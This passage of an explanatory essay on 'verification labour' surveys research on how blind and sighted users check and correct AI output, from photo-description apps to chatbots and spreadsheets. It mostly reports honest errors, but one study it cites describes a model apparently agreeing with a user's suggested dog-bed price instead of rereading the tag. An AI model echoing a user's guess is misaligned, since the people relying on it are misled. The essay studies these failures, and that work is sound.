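# Invisible Verification Labour: How Users of AI Check and Correct Its Output

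## What is verification labour, and what makes it invisible?

Verification labour is the work that users of artificial intelligence (AI) do to check whether its output is right and to correct it when it is wrong. It takes time, attention, skill and favours from other people. Examples include a lawyer looking up every case that a chatbot cites and a blind person feeling a package to check whether a phone app identified it correctly. Researchers have studied blind people's methods most closely, but people do this work wherever they rely on AI, and companies and employers keep no record of most of it.

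*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports an ordinary case from interviews with 26 blind people in the United States. A blind person who worked at a school used Be My AI, an app feature that describes photographs, to get a sense of the staff room. The description included a vending machine, which seemed odd to the user, who had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff lounge. After somebody came in and finished talking with some teachers, the user asked whether there was a vending machine, and there was.

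The user doubted the description because they remembered other staff rooms. To check it, they waited while other people talked and relied on a small favour from a colleague. Almost none of this would leave a trace. The company behind the app might hold a photograph and a description, but it would hold the same for a user who believed the description at once. The school had no reason to record the check. Because the app was right, there was no error to count, although the user went to the same trouble as if the vending machine had not existed.

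### What the term covers

An end user is someone who uses an AI tool for their own purposes or for their job, rather than someone who builds, trains or tests it. Verification is anything a user does to find out whether an AI output is right, before or after relying on it. Asking the colleague was verification, and so is searching for a cited article or running generated code on a known example. Correction is fixing an output that turns out to be wrong, such as by rewriting a paragraph, taking the photograph again or doing the task by hand. Verification labour includes both, and it includes checks that find nothing wrong, because a user who knows that one answer in ten is wrong, but not which one, has to check all ten.

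The word "labour" fits better where checks recur, take time that the user would have spent otherwise, or call on somebody else. People also check newspapers, colleagues and their own arithmetic, and that isn't usually called labour. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholarly work with AI, acknowledges a similar difficulty in applying the vocabulary of labour to activity that a user might describe as just getting set up. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues was so used to hearing "dot corn" for "dot com" that they corrected it without thinking. It would be a stretch to call that labour in the moment, though the habit came from meeting the same error many times.

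End users' checking of AI output is easily confused with two other kinds of human work. Companies pay people to label the pictures and text from which AI systems learn, rank a model's answers, and look for faults before release. Public agencies and firms also appoint staff to review automated decisions, for instance when a person appeals against a refused benefit. Both kinds of work are assigned, so they have a name and usually set hours, a wage and a written record. An end user's checking has none of these by default. An employee whose duties include checking AI drafts is still an end user, whether or not their pay and schedule allow for the checking.

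Research on invisible labour has not always covered such people. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes a prominent strand of research on "backstage" labour, which keeps automated systems running out of sight of the people they serve, and a smaller body of research on work done face to face with customers. Its own subject is the frontline worker who has to carry out an automated decision and deal with a customer who expected something else. A blind person with a phone in a staff room fits neither category, because here the customer is doing the work.

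### Why work goes unseen

The idea of invisible work is much older than chatbots. In its best-known statement, *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) write that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People infer work from indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. The indicators differ between settings, and people negotiate over which of them count.

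The essay (also published in German in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, a 2017 collection of Star's writings) gives the example of a convent. People outside asked the nuns to say a certain number of prayers for the sick or the needy, and there was always a waiting list. A nun too frail to scrub floors could still pray, even from her bed, and inside the convent the shorter list showed that she was working. In another setting, an observer might have thought she was an old woman with nothing to do.

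Housework shows how what counts as work is negotiated. Before the women's movement of the 1970s, many people saw cleaning and child-rearing as acts of love or a natural role. Campaigners insisted that these were work with an economic value, and in May 1996 the Canadian census asked about unpaid work for the first time. Although the tasks themselves had not changed, a government had agreed to a new indicator of work.

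Star and Strauss found that work becomes invisible in more than one way. Employers of domestic servants see the clean floor, and may even supervise the cleaning minute by minute, while treating the cleaner as if she were not in the room. Everybody in a hospital sees the nurses, but people take much of what nurses do for granted as part of "care", and hospitals routinely threw away the nursing notes once a patient had gone home. Sometimes both the worker and the work are invisible, because someone at a distance judges by numbers alone and overlooks whatever does not change them.

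Checking AI output looks most like the nurses' case. Nobody overlooks the user or the tool. The check disappears because a report whose figures somebody has verified looks exactly like a report whose figures nobody has verified. Numbers can then hide it a second time, since a count of documents finished rises by one either way. (Product logs have gaps of their own.)

Recording every check would have drawbacks. A network of more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers classified nursing tasks, partly to win recognition for work that hospitals took for granted. But Star and Strauss point out that this visibility can bring surveillance and more paperwork, and that the nurses also wanted to keep room for their own judgement. AI users would face the same trade-off. An employer who asked staff to log each check would give them another task and learn who distrusts the tool.

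Leaving the work unseen has a price too. In their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Nardi and Engeström (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, list four kinds of invisible work:

- work done in places that others do not see, such as a reference librarian's searches;
- work that passes for routine but needs knowledge and problem-solving, such as a telephone operator's;
- work done by people whom others ignore, such as domestic servants;
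- informal work that is in nobody's job description but that a workplace depends on.

A user's checking belongs mostly under the last of these, though it also has much in common with the second. The introduction also explains that organisations tend to allot no time or staff to such work when they reorganise, because nobody knows it is there. Apple closed its well-regarded company library in this way. One executive who was shown around shortly beforehand remarked that the engineers should already know all this. A manager could similarly set a deadline by how fast an AI tool drafts, and leave out the hour in which somebody checks the draft against its sources.

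Sociologists call much of this background effort articulation work, meaning work that keeps other work on track. (To articulate here means to join parts together.) Strauss, in *Creating Sociological Awareness*, called it "a supra-type of work" because somebody has to fit a project's many tasks and people together. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage from Geoffrey Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out*, defines it as work done in real time "that gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected". Head nurses, secretaries, parents and air traffic controllers do a great deal of it. For example, if the host of a talk forgets to order a projector, somebody has to print a handout in a hurry. A flow chart of the talk would include the speaker and the slides but leave out the printing.

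Verification labour mostly fits this description. An AI output that looks wrong is an unexpected event, and checking it gets the task moving again. But many users do not wait for an output to look wrong. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students, 31 of whom described checking answers from a language model (the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots) against something other than a language model. The interviewers summarise the students' principle as assuming that the output is wrong until checked, which is closer to a routine than to an emergency response. Viana and colleagues still class managing a model's flaws as a modern form of invisible work, one that hides the system's deficits from anyone who looks only at logs and adoption figures.

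Another reason to expect such work to persist as tools improve comes from Star and Strauss. Drawing on the social critic Ivan Illich, they argue that technical help often moves work instead of removing it, sometimes onto the machine and just as often onto other people. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in everyday use, gives a small example in which the model sped up the writing and "multiplied the work of reading". This observation concerns particular users and does not settle whether the extra reading took them more time than the faster writing saved.

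### Invisible work in accessibility

In *The Invisible Work of Accessibility*, Branham and Kane (2015) gave the first account of such work in accessibility research. They studied five workplaces, focusing on one blind employee in each, by walking through the offices and interviewing the employees and their sighted colleagues. They counted 105 accessibility problems. Software was the largest source, at 42.6%, and others included office machines, posters and handwritten notes. On average, the closest sighted colleague was unaware of 47% of the problems that the blind employee had named.

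With only five participants, the percentages are weak evidence about offices in general. But they concern people who worked side by side, and show that even a friendly colleague a few feet away can miss this kind of work, whether or not a computer records it. Branham and Kane also found a reason for employees to keep it quiet. They had become their own technical support, tracking down faults between office programs and the screen readers that speak text aloud, and they hesitated to ask for help with anything inessential for fear of seeming needy. The question about the vending machine, asked casually once the others had stopped talking, seems similarly cautious, though no such motive is given in the interview.

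The 2015 study was about access to information before anyone could ask an AI system to describe it. Access is still a problem. For *Accessibility-Driven Information Transformations in Mixed-Visual Ability Work Teams*, Zhao, Nacenta and colleagues (2026) had 23 blind, low-vision and sighted professionals keep diaries for five working days, and documented 36 cases in which somebody had to convert a document or diagram into a form that a colleague could use. AI tools can do part of that conversion, but the user then has to check whether it is right.

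### How visual assistance tools arrive at an answer

A visual assistance tool is an app that describes images, objects or text to blind and low-vision people, through AI or a human helper. The user typically points a phone camera at something and listens to the description. The errors that can occur depend on how the tool turns the picture into words.

Text recognition software finds the characters in a photograph and puts them into a reading order. Alharbi and colleagues explain that the software tends to read across the same horizontal line, which works for a single-column letter but fails for a table. One participant trying to follow the recipe on a brownie box heard a little of the nutrition information, a couple of lines of the recipe, and then more nutrition information. Alharbi and colleagues also cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy but printed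 Arabic with less than 75%.

Object recognition software compares a picture with the kinds of things it was trained on, or looks up a product by its barcode. It does worse with things that were rare in the training pictures or are missing from the product list. The person who asked about the vending machine also shopped at a small Mexican grocery, and could spend about six minutes finding the barcode on a packet only to hear that Microsoft's Seeing AI app did not recognise the product.

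Be My AI, by contrast, used GPT-4 when Alharbi and colleagues held their interviews in September and October 2023. GPT-4 is a language model from OpenAI that could take a photograph as input. Such a model generates its description piece by piece, based on which words are likely given the picture and the words so far. The user can also ask follow-up questions.

Human helpers are the remaining option. Be My Eyes connects the user with a sighted volunteer, and Aira with a trained agent for a fee. People are well suited to complicated tasks and questions of taste, such as whether a shirt goes with a jacket, but reaching one can take time or money. Most users in the study used several of these tools. All 26 used Seeing AI, and 22 also used Be My Eyes.

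Some errors are easy to notice. A listener who hears a web address end in "dot corn" can tell that it was misread, and a message that the app cannot recognise a packet makes the failure clear. Errors that sound plausible are harder to detect. Seeing AI read the date "10/01" in one participant's work document as October 1st, when it meant January 10th. October 1st is a plausible deadline, so a listener who never hears the raw characters has no reason to suspect a mistake. Another participant tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and the description included brands that the bar did not sell. The participant guessed that the model had recognised one tequila, inferred that the bottle beside it was another, and made up a name for it.

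That guess is consistent with how language models work. The same process produces a brand name that is legible on the label and one that is merely likely to be on such a shelf, so both appear in the same grammar and assured tone. The commercial apps of the time also did not provide confidence ratings. To catch the error, a user needs information from outside the sentence. A sighted person can look at the shelf. The participant in the bar remembered it from many earlier visits, but would not have had that advantage in an unfamiliar bar. Whether an answer sounds odd is a poor guide, since the vending machine that sounded wrong was really there and the plausible October deadline was off by more than eight months.

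## How do blind people check what an AI tells them about things they cannot see?

A blind person needs outside information to check an app's description, which may come from memory, touch or hearing, from a sighted person, or from another device. Alharbi and colleagues grouped the checks people described to them into four methods along these lines. The apps have changed a lot since then, but researchers were still finding the same methods in 2026, along with variants for chatbots and spreadsheets.

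### The interviews of autumn 2023

Alharbi and colleagues recruited participants through the US National Federation of the Blind. More than 300 people filled in a survey, the researchers contacted about 50 of them, and 26 completed a video interview lasting 45 minutes to an hour. All 26 used visual assistance tools at least weekly. Twenty-five were totally blind, about half of them with some perception of light, and one had low vision. Their average age was about 41 and only one was over 65, so the study provides little evidence about older users.

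Before the interview, participants sent in three examples of their own use of the apps, chosen to cover output they trusted, output they doubted and output they were unsure about. The interviewers then asked participants why they thought the app had produced each result. Starting from particular cases is a sensible way to study a habit that people may hardly notice in themselves, but it unavoidably misses errors the user never noticed.

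After receiving the first few examples, the researchers realised that their request could also create more checking, because participants might have to search their own photographs for private details they could not see. They asked people not to photograph identity papers, bank cards or medical information just for the study.

Many of the errors, including the January deadline that Seeing AI read out as October 1st, came from the layout of a page. A student listening to a class schedule laid out as a table had to keep working out which professor went with which class. Seeing AI also read the words next to a checkbox without mentioning the box, and read the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for answers. Listeners are less likely to suspect omissions like these than a garbled word, because everything they hear is correct.

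Other errors depended on language and culture. Neither Seeing AI nor Envision AI, another reading app, gave one participant usable results for Korean text, and a Khmer speaker found that few tools catered to Khmer. When a page of the Quran had Arabic and English side by side, Seeing AI did not support the Arabic and also failed to capture the English. It described the picture on the Khmer speaker's T-shirt, an Apsara (a crowned female dancer), as an animal. The owner rejected this at once because they knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it.

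These errors are a poor guide to the mistakes current apps make. Be My AI was open only to test users at the time, and seven of the 26 had it. Seeing AI, TapTapSee (an app that identifies objects) and Aira all added language models after the interviews ended. The methods of checking are less dated, because they depend more on what the user knows and can reach than on how a particular app works.

### Low-risk trials

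In a low-risk trial, a person learns when to trust an AI tool by using it where they already know the answer or where an error would do little harm. The participant who photographed a familiar bar with Be My AI was doing this, and learned that the app might supply a name for a bottle it could not identify. Afterwards they mostly used the app where they "already have the data" and were reluctant to make it their only source.

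When Alharbi and colleagues asked participants what advice they would give a beginner, most suggested playing with the apps to find their strengths and weaknesses. One warned against testing on anything where a wrong answer would matter. Over time, people learned to recognise typical errors. One participant heard "Heetos" and knew that the packet contained Cheetos. People also learned to avoid tasks where errors were likely and hard to catch, such as finding a dropped object or checking clothes for stains.

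*Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate trial. The team interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users in the United States between April and September 2024, and also studied records of a blind team member's own use of AI tools at home. He asked Be My AI to describe the control panel of a radiator, then switched buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the description would change with the panel and stay consistent otherwise.

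This is close to how an engineer would test a sensor, but he knew only which buttons he had pressed, not what the panel looked like afterwards. He could therefore test whether the answers were consistent, but not whether they were true. When he later checked with his partner, he learned that the descriptions had included details that did not match the panel, such as a green power button when the button had no light. He described this discovery as a turning point in how far he trusted the app.

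Even what a user learns from a successful trial may go out of date when the app changes. One woman in the study by Tang and colleagues asked sighted friends for their three favourite photographs and why they chose them, to learn what to ask Be My AI about how a picture looks. She picked up some useful questions, such as whether her finger was in the shot. But she felt that the models were changing almost daily, and was not sure that what she had learned would stay true.

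### Touch, hearing and a cane

Some checks take only a second. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues could shake a can and get a fair idea from the sound whether it held beans, corn or tomatoes. An app described another participant's package as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar. The participant felt the package, which had cellophane stretched around it like a pack of meat, and recognised three cobs of corn from the supermarket.

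Touch can even help people check colour indirectly. A participant was looking for a lavender dress shirt, and Seeing AI described the one in their hands as light blue. They were fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one. The participant recognised the shirt by touch and remembered its colour, which somebody had presumably told them. The check therefore works only for things that the person has handled before and that feel different from one another. It could not distinguish two shirts of the same cut and cloth, and shaking a can would not help someone identify an unfamiliar soup.

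Blind people can check where an AI says something is by going there. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people practise with Be My AI in a lab and then use it at home for ten days, collecting 418 interactions in total. One lab task was to find an exit door. A woman who was new to this kind of tool said she had no problem trusting AI, given the results she was seeing. She still used her cane to find the door, and said she asked herself whether the app had been right or she had done something wrong. Other participants walked up to an object and touched it.

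Such checks come after the user has acted on the answer. This hardly matters in a lab, but it matters more when someone follows an AI tool's advice on repairing a computer, the subject of *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026). Blind users in that study described carrying out each instruction, listening to what the screen reader announced, and often retracing their steps to make sure nothing else had changed. One participant tried the suggested steps for a setting in JAWS, a widely used screen reader, two or three times in case they had missed something, but the advice was wrong. Trying out instructions in this way carries a particular risk for blind users, because a bad instruction can disturb the accessibility settings they need in order to hear what has happened.

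### Sighted assistance

Sighted assistance is help from a person who can see, whether a relative, a bystander, a volunteer or a paid agent. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues planned it when a lot was at stake and otherwise asked when it was convenient. One would find somebody if an important answer seemed off. Another, still a little sceptical of the app, asked the driver of a paratransit service, which carries disabled passengers, what colour their shirt was. The question about the vending machine was equally casual.

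Some participants also planned ahead to avoid problems. One wanted an app to read the amount due on a utility bill, and first asked their father where to point the camera so that the picture would show the amount but not the account number. The amount is always in the same place on the page, so the participant only had to ask once. Another tried out text recognition when little was at risk, going over the results with a sighted partner to learn where it fails, and concluded that it has trouble with colourful packaging.

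People have kept this division of labour as the tools have improved. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (*More Than Just Access*, 2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States. Participants accepted an AI tool in place of a person for drafting an email or preparing a presentation, but preferred a human for financial and medical information and for anything critical to finding their way. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found the same preference for medication.

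Dey and colleagues point out that this arrangement has a weakness because the user must know beforehand which answers will matter. A user may not know whether a letter is an advertisement or a final demand. If an app misreads a final demand as an advertisement, the user has little reason to call anybody.

Sighted people can also be wrong. One man told Tang and colleagues about an online post discussing a picture. An AI tool had described the picture as showing a person's hands on a braille book, and a trained Aira agent agreed. When the post's writer shared the description with a group, it proved misleading, since the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. Perhaps the agent had seen the AI description first and was swayed by it. Several interviewees also found that sighted people vary in how well they describe things. One asked her mother about colours, her father about cars and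 an artist friend about art.

Many users were drawn to AI partly because it spared them the social burden of asking people for help. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, mostly in 2024, who valued AI because it let them bother sighted colleagues less often. But language models sometimes make things up, or "hallucinate", and the only way to check a description of a diagram might be to ask those same colleagues. One participant said that blind engineers stood to gain the most from the tools but were probably the group "least able to tell whether they're hallucinating". The employees whom Branham and Kane met in 2015 already disliked asking for help with anything inessential, and blind workers still have to ask when an AI answer needs a colleague's confirmation.

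Deaf and hard-of-hearing people use a similar method to check systems that recognise sounds and alert the user. Alharbi and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which users asked hearing people they trusted whether an alert was false. This method helps with false alerts, but users have no prompt to ask about a doorbell that the system misses. Blind people face the same limit, since they are unlikely to ask a passer-by about the checkbox that the app left out.

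### Cross-referencing

Cross-referencing means comparing an AI output with another app, device, website or document. In its simplest form, the user reads the same text again with a different tool or mode. One participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues skimmed letters from college with Seeing AI and also put them through a portable scanner. Another got a message in Seeing AI's document mode that no image was visible, switched to its short-text mode, and found that there was text after all. However, the short-text mode started again from the top whenever the camera moved.

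The most convincing check in the study was a phone call. A participant who worked at a school wanted to give their family an emergency number, so they had Be My AI read the extension from the office phone and then dialled it. The phone in front of them would have rung if the number was right, but the call went to the school counsellor's line. Dialling didn't depend on reading an image, so it couldn't repeat the app's mistake, and the participant could hear the result without help.

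Few cross-checks are that good. When another participant heard an unfamiliar brand name from Seeing AI, they would search online to see whether the brand existed for that kind of product. This can expose an invented or garbled name, but it cannot confirm that the packet in the kitchen is that brand, since the app might have mistaken one real brand for another.

Sometimes a second source only adds to the doubt. The same participant photographed a room to find out what was in it, and TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave conflicting descriptions, with a clock in one and a hat in the other. The participant couldn't tell which was wrong, and wondered whether the object was either of them. In another case, somebody looking for a setting on a grill could tell that Be My AI had listed the buttons in the wrong order, because they had a rough idea of the layout. They had no second source to try, because the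 buttons were marked with symbols and Seeing AI was designed to read text.

By 2026 people had worked out more systematic checks. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, report on six interviews. One participant scans the barcode on a can and, if it comes up as beans, checks whether the AI tool also describes the can as beans. The scanner identifies the product by looking up a number in a database, so glare or a fancy label is unlikely to mislead the scanner and the AI tool in the same way.

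Users can test the AI tool at low risk by asking it about a can they have already identified by barcode. The result may help them decide how far to believe the tool's description of something without a barcode. This method doesn't work when a product is missing from the database, as happened to the shopper at the small Mexican grocery.

Another participant took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the word "bottle" if it came up three times. This is a reasonable way to guard against a blurred or badly aimed photograph, but it works less well if the model consistently misidentifies that kind of object, because all the pictures go to the same model. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues describe a woman who similarly asked about blacks, greys and navies a couple of times to see whether the answer stayed the same, which it might even if the model confused navy with black.

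The wording of a follow-up question also matters. A man in their study photographed a dog bed in a shop and was told it cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the new answer was yes. The researchers could not tell whether the model had reread the price tag or just followed his suggestion. Asking it to read the price again, without suggesting a figure, would have been a better test, though that is a less natural question for someone who already has a fairly good idea of what a dog bed costs.

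### From photographs to spreadsheets

The same problem arises when AI produces the work as well as describing it. Microsoft's *Use Copilot in Excel with a screen reader*, a help page for its AI assistant, says it is important to review, edit and verify anything Copilot creates. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed what following such advice involves in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*.

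Researchers watched 12 blind screen-reader users, 11 of them totally blind, in remote sessions of about two hours. Each participant used their own screen reader and preferred AI tool, most often ChatGPT. Some analysed inflation in 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, which included looking for trends and making a chart. The others worked on a marksheet for 100 students, adding formulas and colouring cells according to their values. A screen reader presents a spreadsheet one cell at a time, so an AI tool that can act on a plain-language request saves a lot of navigation, though checking the result can require much of that navigation again.

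Perera and colleagues found five ways of checking:

- inspecting cells with the screen reader, or using Excel's own functions to sort, search and filter by colour;
- questioning the same AI tool again, asking for its code or reasoning, or starting a new chat so that the earlier answer would not influence the next one;
- giving the output to a different AI tool, which nine of the 12 did, especially for anything visual;
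- asking a sighted person, which all but one said they would do for visual tasks;
- comparing the result with what they already knew about the data.

Most of these are versions of the methods from 2023. Users no longer check by touch, because a chart on a screen has nothing to feel, and they partly rely on Excel's own functions instead. These functions work well for questions about numbers. To check which country had the highest inflation, a user can sort the column and listen to the top row, and the sorting does not depend on a language model.

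Blind users have no equivalent way to check a chart. Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were in visual tasks, and users missed about half of those. Charts were missing or had wrong data points, legends appeared twice, and cells had the wrong colour or none. Users often sent a screenshot to a second AI tool, such as Be My AI or the picture describer in their screen reader, but a screenshot leaves out anything off screen.

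Matching answers from separate chats or separate models sometimes gave participants false confidence, whereas the conflicting answers in the clock and hat example left the user in doubt. Different language models can have correlated errors, meaning they tend to fail on the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Ten of the 12 participants gained confidence from reading the AI tool's step-by-step reasoning, although screen readers often skipped the button that opened it. That confidence doesn't mean they caught mistakes, because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong chart. One participant admitted to going along with an answer even though the data was wrong. The researchers also found that people trusted accessible and reputable interfaces more readily.

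None of the 12 participants skipped checking altogether. The study gives no reason to expect the same for every spreadsheet that blind people make at work, and I would not expect it. The participants had a researcher watching, a task that called for accuracy, and two hours. The study does show how much checking even determined users had to do, and where it stopped helping.

### Living with answers that are only partly right

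Tang and colleagues argue that "verification" is too narrow a word for much of this checking. Their interviewees expected AI tools, like people and websites, to be wrong in places. They usually kept adjusting their understanding instead of testing an answer once and deciding whether it was true. The researchers call this attitude "everyday uncertainty".

Some people found uses for AI answers that they did not fully believe. One man used AI descriptions to choose photographs to post online. He had found that the models could usually tell scenery from people, and a misnamed palm tree did not affect his choice. He also had ChatGPT outline articles so that he would know how many main points to listen for, but he still read the articles because he did not fully trust the outlines. Another man asked Google's Gemini about American national strategy. He estimated that half the links were wrong or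 dead, but the answer gave him good keywords for an ordinary web search.

The blind member of the research team learned the parts of a roof in a similar way. He asked ChatGPT to explain terms such as fascia and eaves. He then put the explanation into his own words, asked whether eaves were like the edge of a hat, and was told that this was a good way to describe them. He still treated his understanding as provisional and refined it a few days later while talking with a repair person.

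This is a fair correction to any account that treats every answer as simply right or wrong. It applies best where a rough answer is good enough, or where a thing can reasonably be described in several ways. It doesn't apply to a telephone extension or the dose on a medicine bottle, which is either right or wrong. People who tolerate errors also still have work to do. The man with the outlines still read the articles, and someone who uses a faulty answer for its keywords still has to do the search. One interviewee nearly microwaved a package of macaroni and cheese that Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie, and he was glad he had checked whether the identification was correct.

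### Hardest to check where it is most needed

All of these checks need something the AI tool did not supply. A woman in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and got February 2024. She knew the salad could not be that old, but she could not have caught an error of four days this way, and four days is enough to matter. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where the layout was complicated and they had no easy way to check.

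Dey and colleagues make the general point that users find it easiest to check an answer when they already know something about the subject, but often turn to the tool because they do not. One of their participants caught a wrong measurement through knowledge of the field, although nothing in the output indicated a problem. Someone without that knowledge would have been less likely to spot the error, despite needing the measurement more.

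In *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023), disabled researchers describe cases from their own work in which checking an AI output required the same kind of help that the AI was there to provide. For example, someone who asks AI to summarise a paper because they have difficulty reading it would have to read the paper to check the summary.

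Blind people can check some AI descriptions without sighted help, as the person who dialled the extension and the one who felt the corn did. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind makers and 3D modelling, describes blind users as unable to confirm independently whether AI-generated visual content is accurate. That is too strong as a general statement about AI descriptions, but it is much closer to the truth for a photograph of a stranger, the colours in a chart or the look of a 3D model on a screen, where there is nothing to touch, dial or remember.

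Users may also misjudge the cause of an error. Several people told Alharbi and colleagues that they wondered whether the app or their own photography had caused a bad result, and they had no good way to inspect the picture. Sakib and colleagues found that participants often blamed themselves, for poor lighting or for holding the phone too close. They would sometimes have been right, but a person who assumes the photograph was at fault will take another one and may never doubt the model.

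AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on the user's behalf, make most of these methods harder to use. A user can keep checking a can of beans by shaking it, scanning it and photographing it from four sides, but an agent may misread something in the second of ten steps and base the other eight on that mistake. Sakib and colleagues note that a user can't check a scheduling decision by taking three photographs of it, and that calling a sighted volunteer is little help once the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase.

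## How do other users check AI output, and when do they skip it?

Sighted users can check a description of a photograph at a glance, but eyesight doesn't help them tell whether a chatbot has cited a real article or applied the right tax rule. For such questions, sighted people use several of the same checks as blind people. They compare the answer with what they know, look it up elsewhere, try a second AI tool or ask somebody. They also skip checking much of the time, often for sensible reasons.

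### What people say they do

Few researchers have asked the general public about checking. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Their sample matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and household income. About 63% used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce new text or images) at least rarely. Of all respondents, 70% said that it makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said that it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers, so not knowing that AI makes mistakes can explain only part of why people skip checking.

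The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. They received 951 answers and excluded 61 as irrelevant. Of the remaining 890 people, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the results with another source, usually a search engine or a website. Some followed the links that the AI tool gave, tried a second tool or asked an expert. Some also reread the output for tone, grammar or relevance.

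These figures probably overstate how much checking people do. The question came after two others about how often AI makes mistakes, which may have reminded people that they ought to check, and nobody observed whether they did. "Sometimes" could also mean every second answer or one in fifty. The 25% figure for comparing sources, however, is closer to a minimum, because people volunteered their methods, and someone who wrote only that they always check may well use a search engine too. The population of users has also grown since the survey, and newer users may have different habits. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polls in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% the following April.

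How researchers ask about checking affects the answers they get. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China in July and August 2026, and 91.6% agreed that they verify AI output. The students only had to agree with a statement, listed among others about responsible use. While 89.1% felt they had become more efficient, only 74.4% felt they had become better at judging the output's accuracy. One student looked up data and citations in authoritative sources but told the interviewers that "my judgment is not yet that strong".

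Questions about particular tasks give a lower figure. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Critical thinking included planning a request and adapting the answer as well as checking it, so the share of tasks with a check was presumably lower. Comparing an answer with an outside source was mentioned by 114 participants. For example, a nurse compared a leaflet ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 participants mentioned looking at the sources the AI tool cited.

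Self-reports of this kind do seem related to performance. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire on how much people verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and reflect on their reliance on it. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. This suggests that people who describe themselves as careful are more careful than others, but it doesn't show what share of answers anyone checks.

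### Reasons for checking and for not bothering

People in the US survey often checked because of a bad experience, such as a chatbot giving them references that did not exist. Others did not want to send a client something wrong or look stupid in front of readers, and one said that company policy required the check. A pharmacist in the study by Lee and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write her professional development records, and double-checked them because an error might get her suspended.

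Many of the people who didn't check were using AI for entertainment or something else that didn't matter much to them. Some said that checking would defeat the purpose, since they used AI to save time, and one person blamed laziness. Others trusted the tool, a few of them because it has access to the whole internet. That is a poor reason, since the internet contains plenty of errors and a model can also make up claims that appear nowhere on it. Others trusted it because they had checked at first and found the answers good. That is a much better reason if the early checks could have caught mistakes and the later questions were similar.

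Lee and colleagues counted the reasons their participants gave for not thinking critically. The most common was trust in the tool or reliance on it, which 83 of the 319 participants mentioned. Participants cited trouble judging the answer 58 times, the task being trivial 55 times and lack of time 44 times. A sales representative said there wasn't much room to ponder the results, because missing a daily quota could mean losing the job. Eleven participants did not see checking as their responsibility. One of them wrote marketing copy that another part of the team checked, which is reasonable as long as those colleagues have time to check it.

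These people would need different things to start checking. Someone who thinks a task is trivial may be right to skip the check. The sales representative might check if the quota left another ten minutes, but someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to check no matter how much time they have.

Confidence was also related to checking. People who were more confident in the AI tool were less likely to report thinking critically about the task, and the odds were about half as high for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the output, were more likely to report it. The survey can't show whether confidence leads people to skip checks, or whether people who skip checks find fewer errors and so become more confident.

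### Which warnings people like

Kelley and colleagues also tested the wording of warnings. They showed respondents short explanations and labels for imaginary AI products, and asked them to highlight words they liked or found helpful and words they disliked or found unhelpful. Respondents liked advice to check the output more than reminders that AI can be wrong. In one explanation, 1.4 people liked the statement that AI can make mistakes for each person who disliked it, compared with 3.9 for the next sentence, which told people to check and verify the information before using it.

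Many respondents wanted more detail on how to check AI output, how often AI is wrong, and which subjects it is more reliable on. One said that having to check seems to defeat the purpose of AI, and asked for quick and easy ways to do it.

On this basis the researchers, several of whom work at Google, recommend giving users practical advice on checking, which the respondents asked for. They also advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users, but the evidence for this is weaker because the test measured which phrases people liked. People might dislike a warning that makes them check more, or like advice they then ignore. To find out, researchers would have to observe what users do with answers that contain errors.

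### When a client will see the result

People check more carefully when someone outside the business will see their work. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, including a law firm, a fashion designer and a telecoms company. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, so some of the faults people described are out of date, such as a version of ChatGPT that had no information after September 2021.

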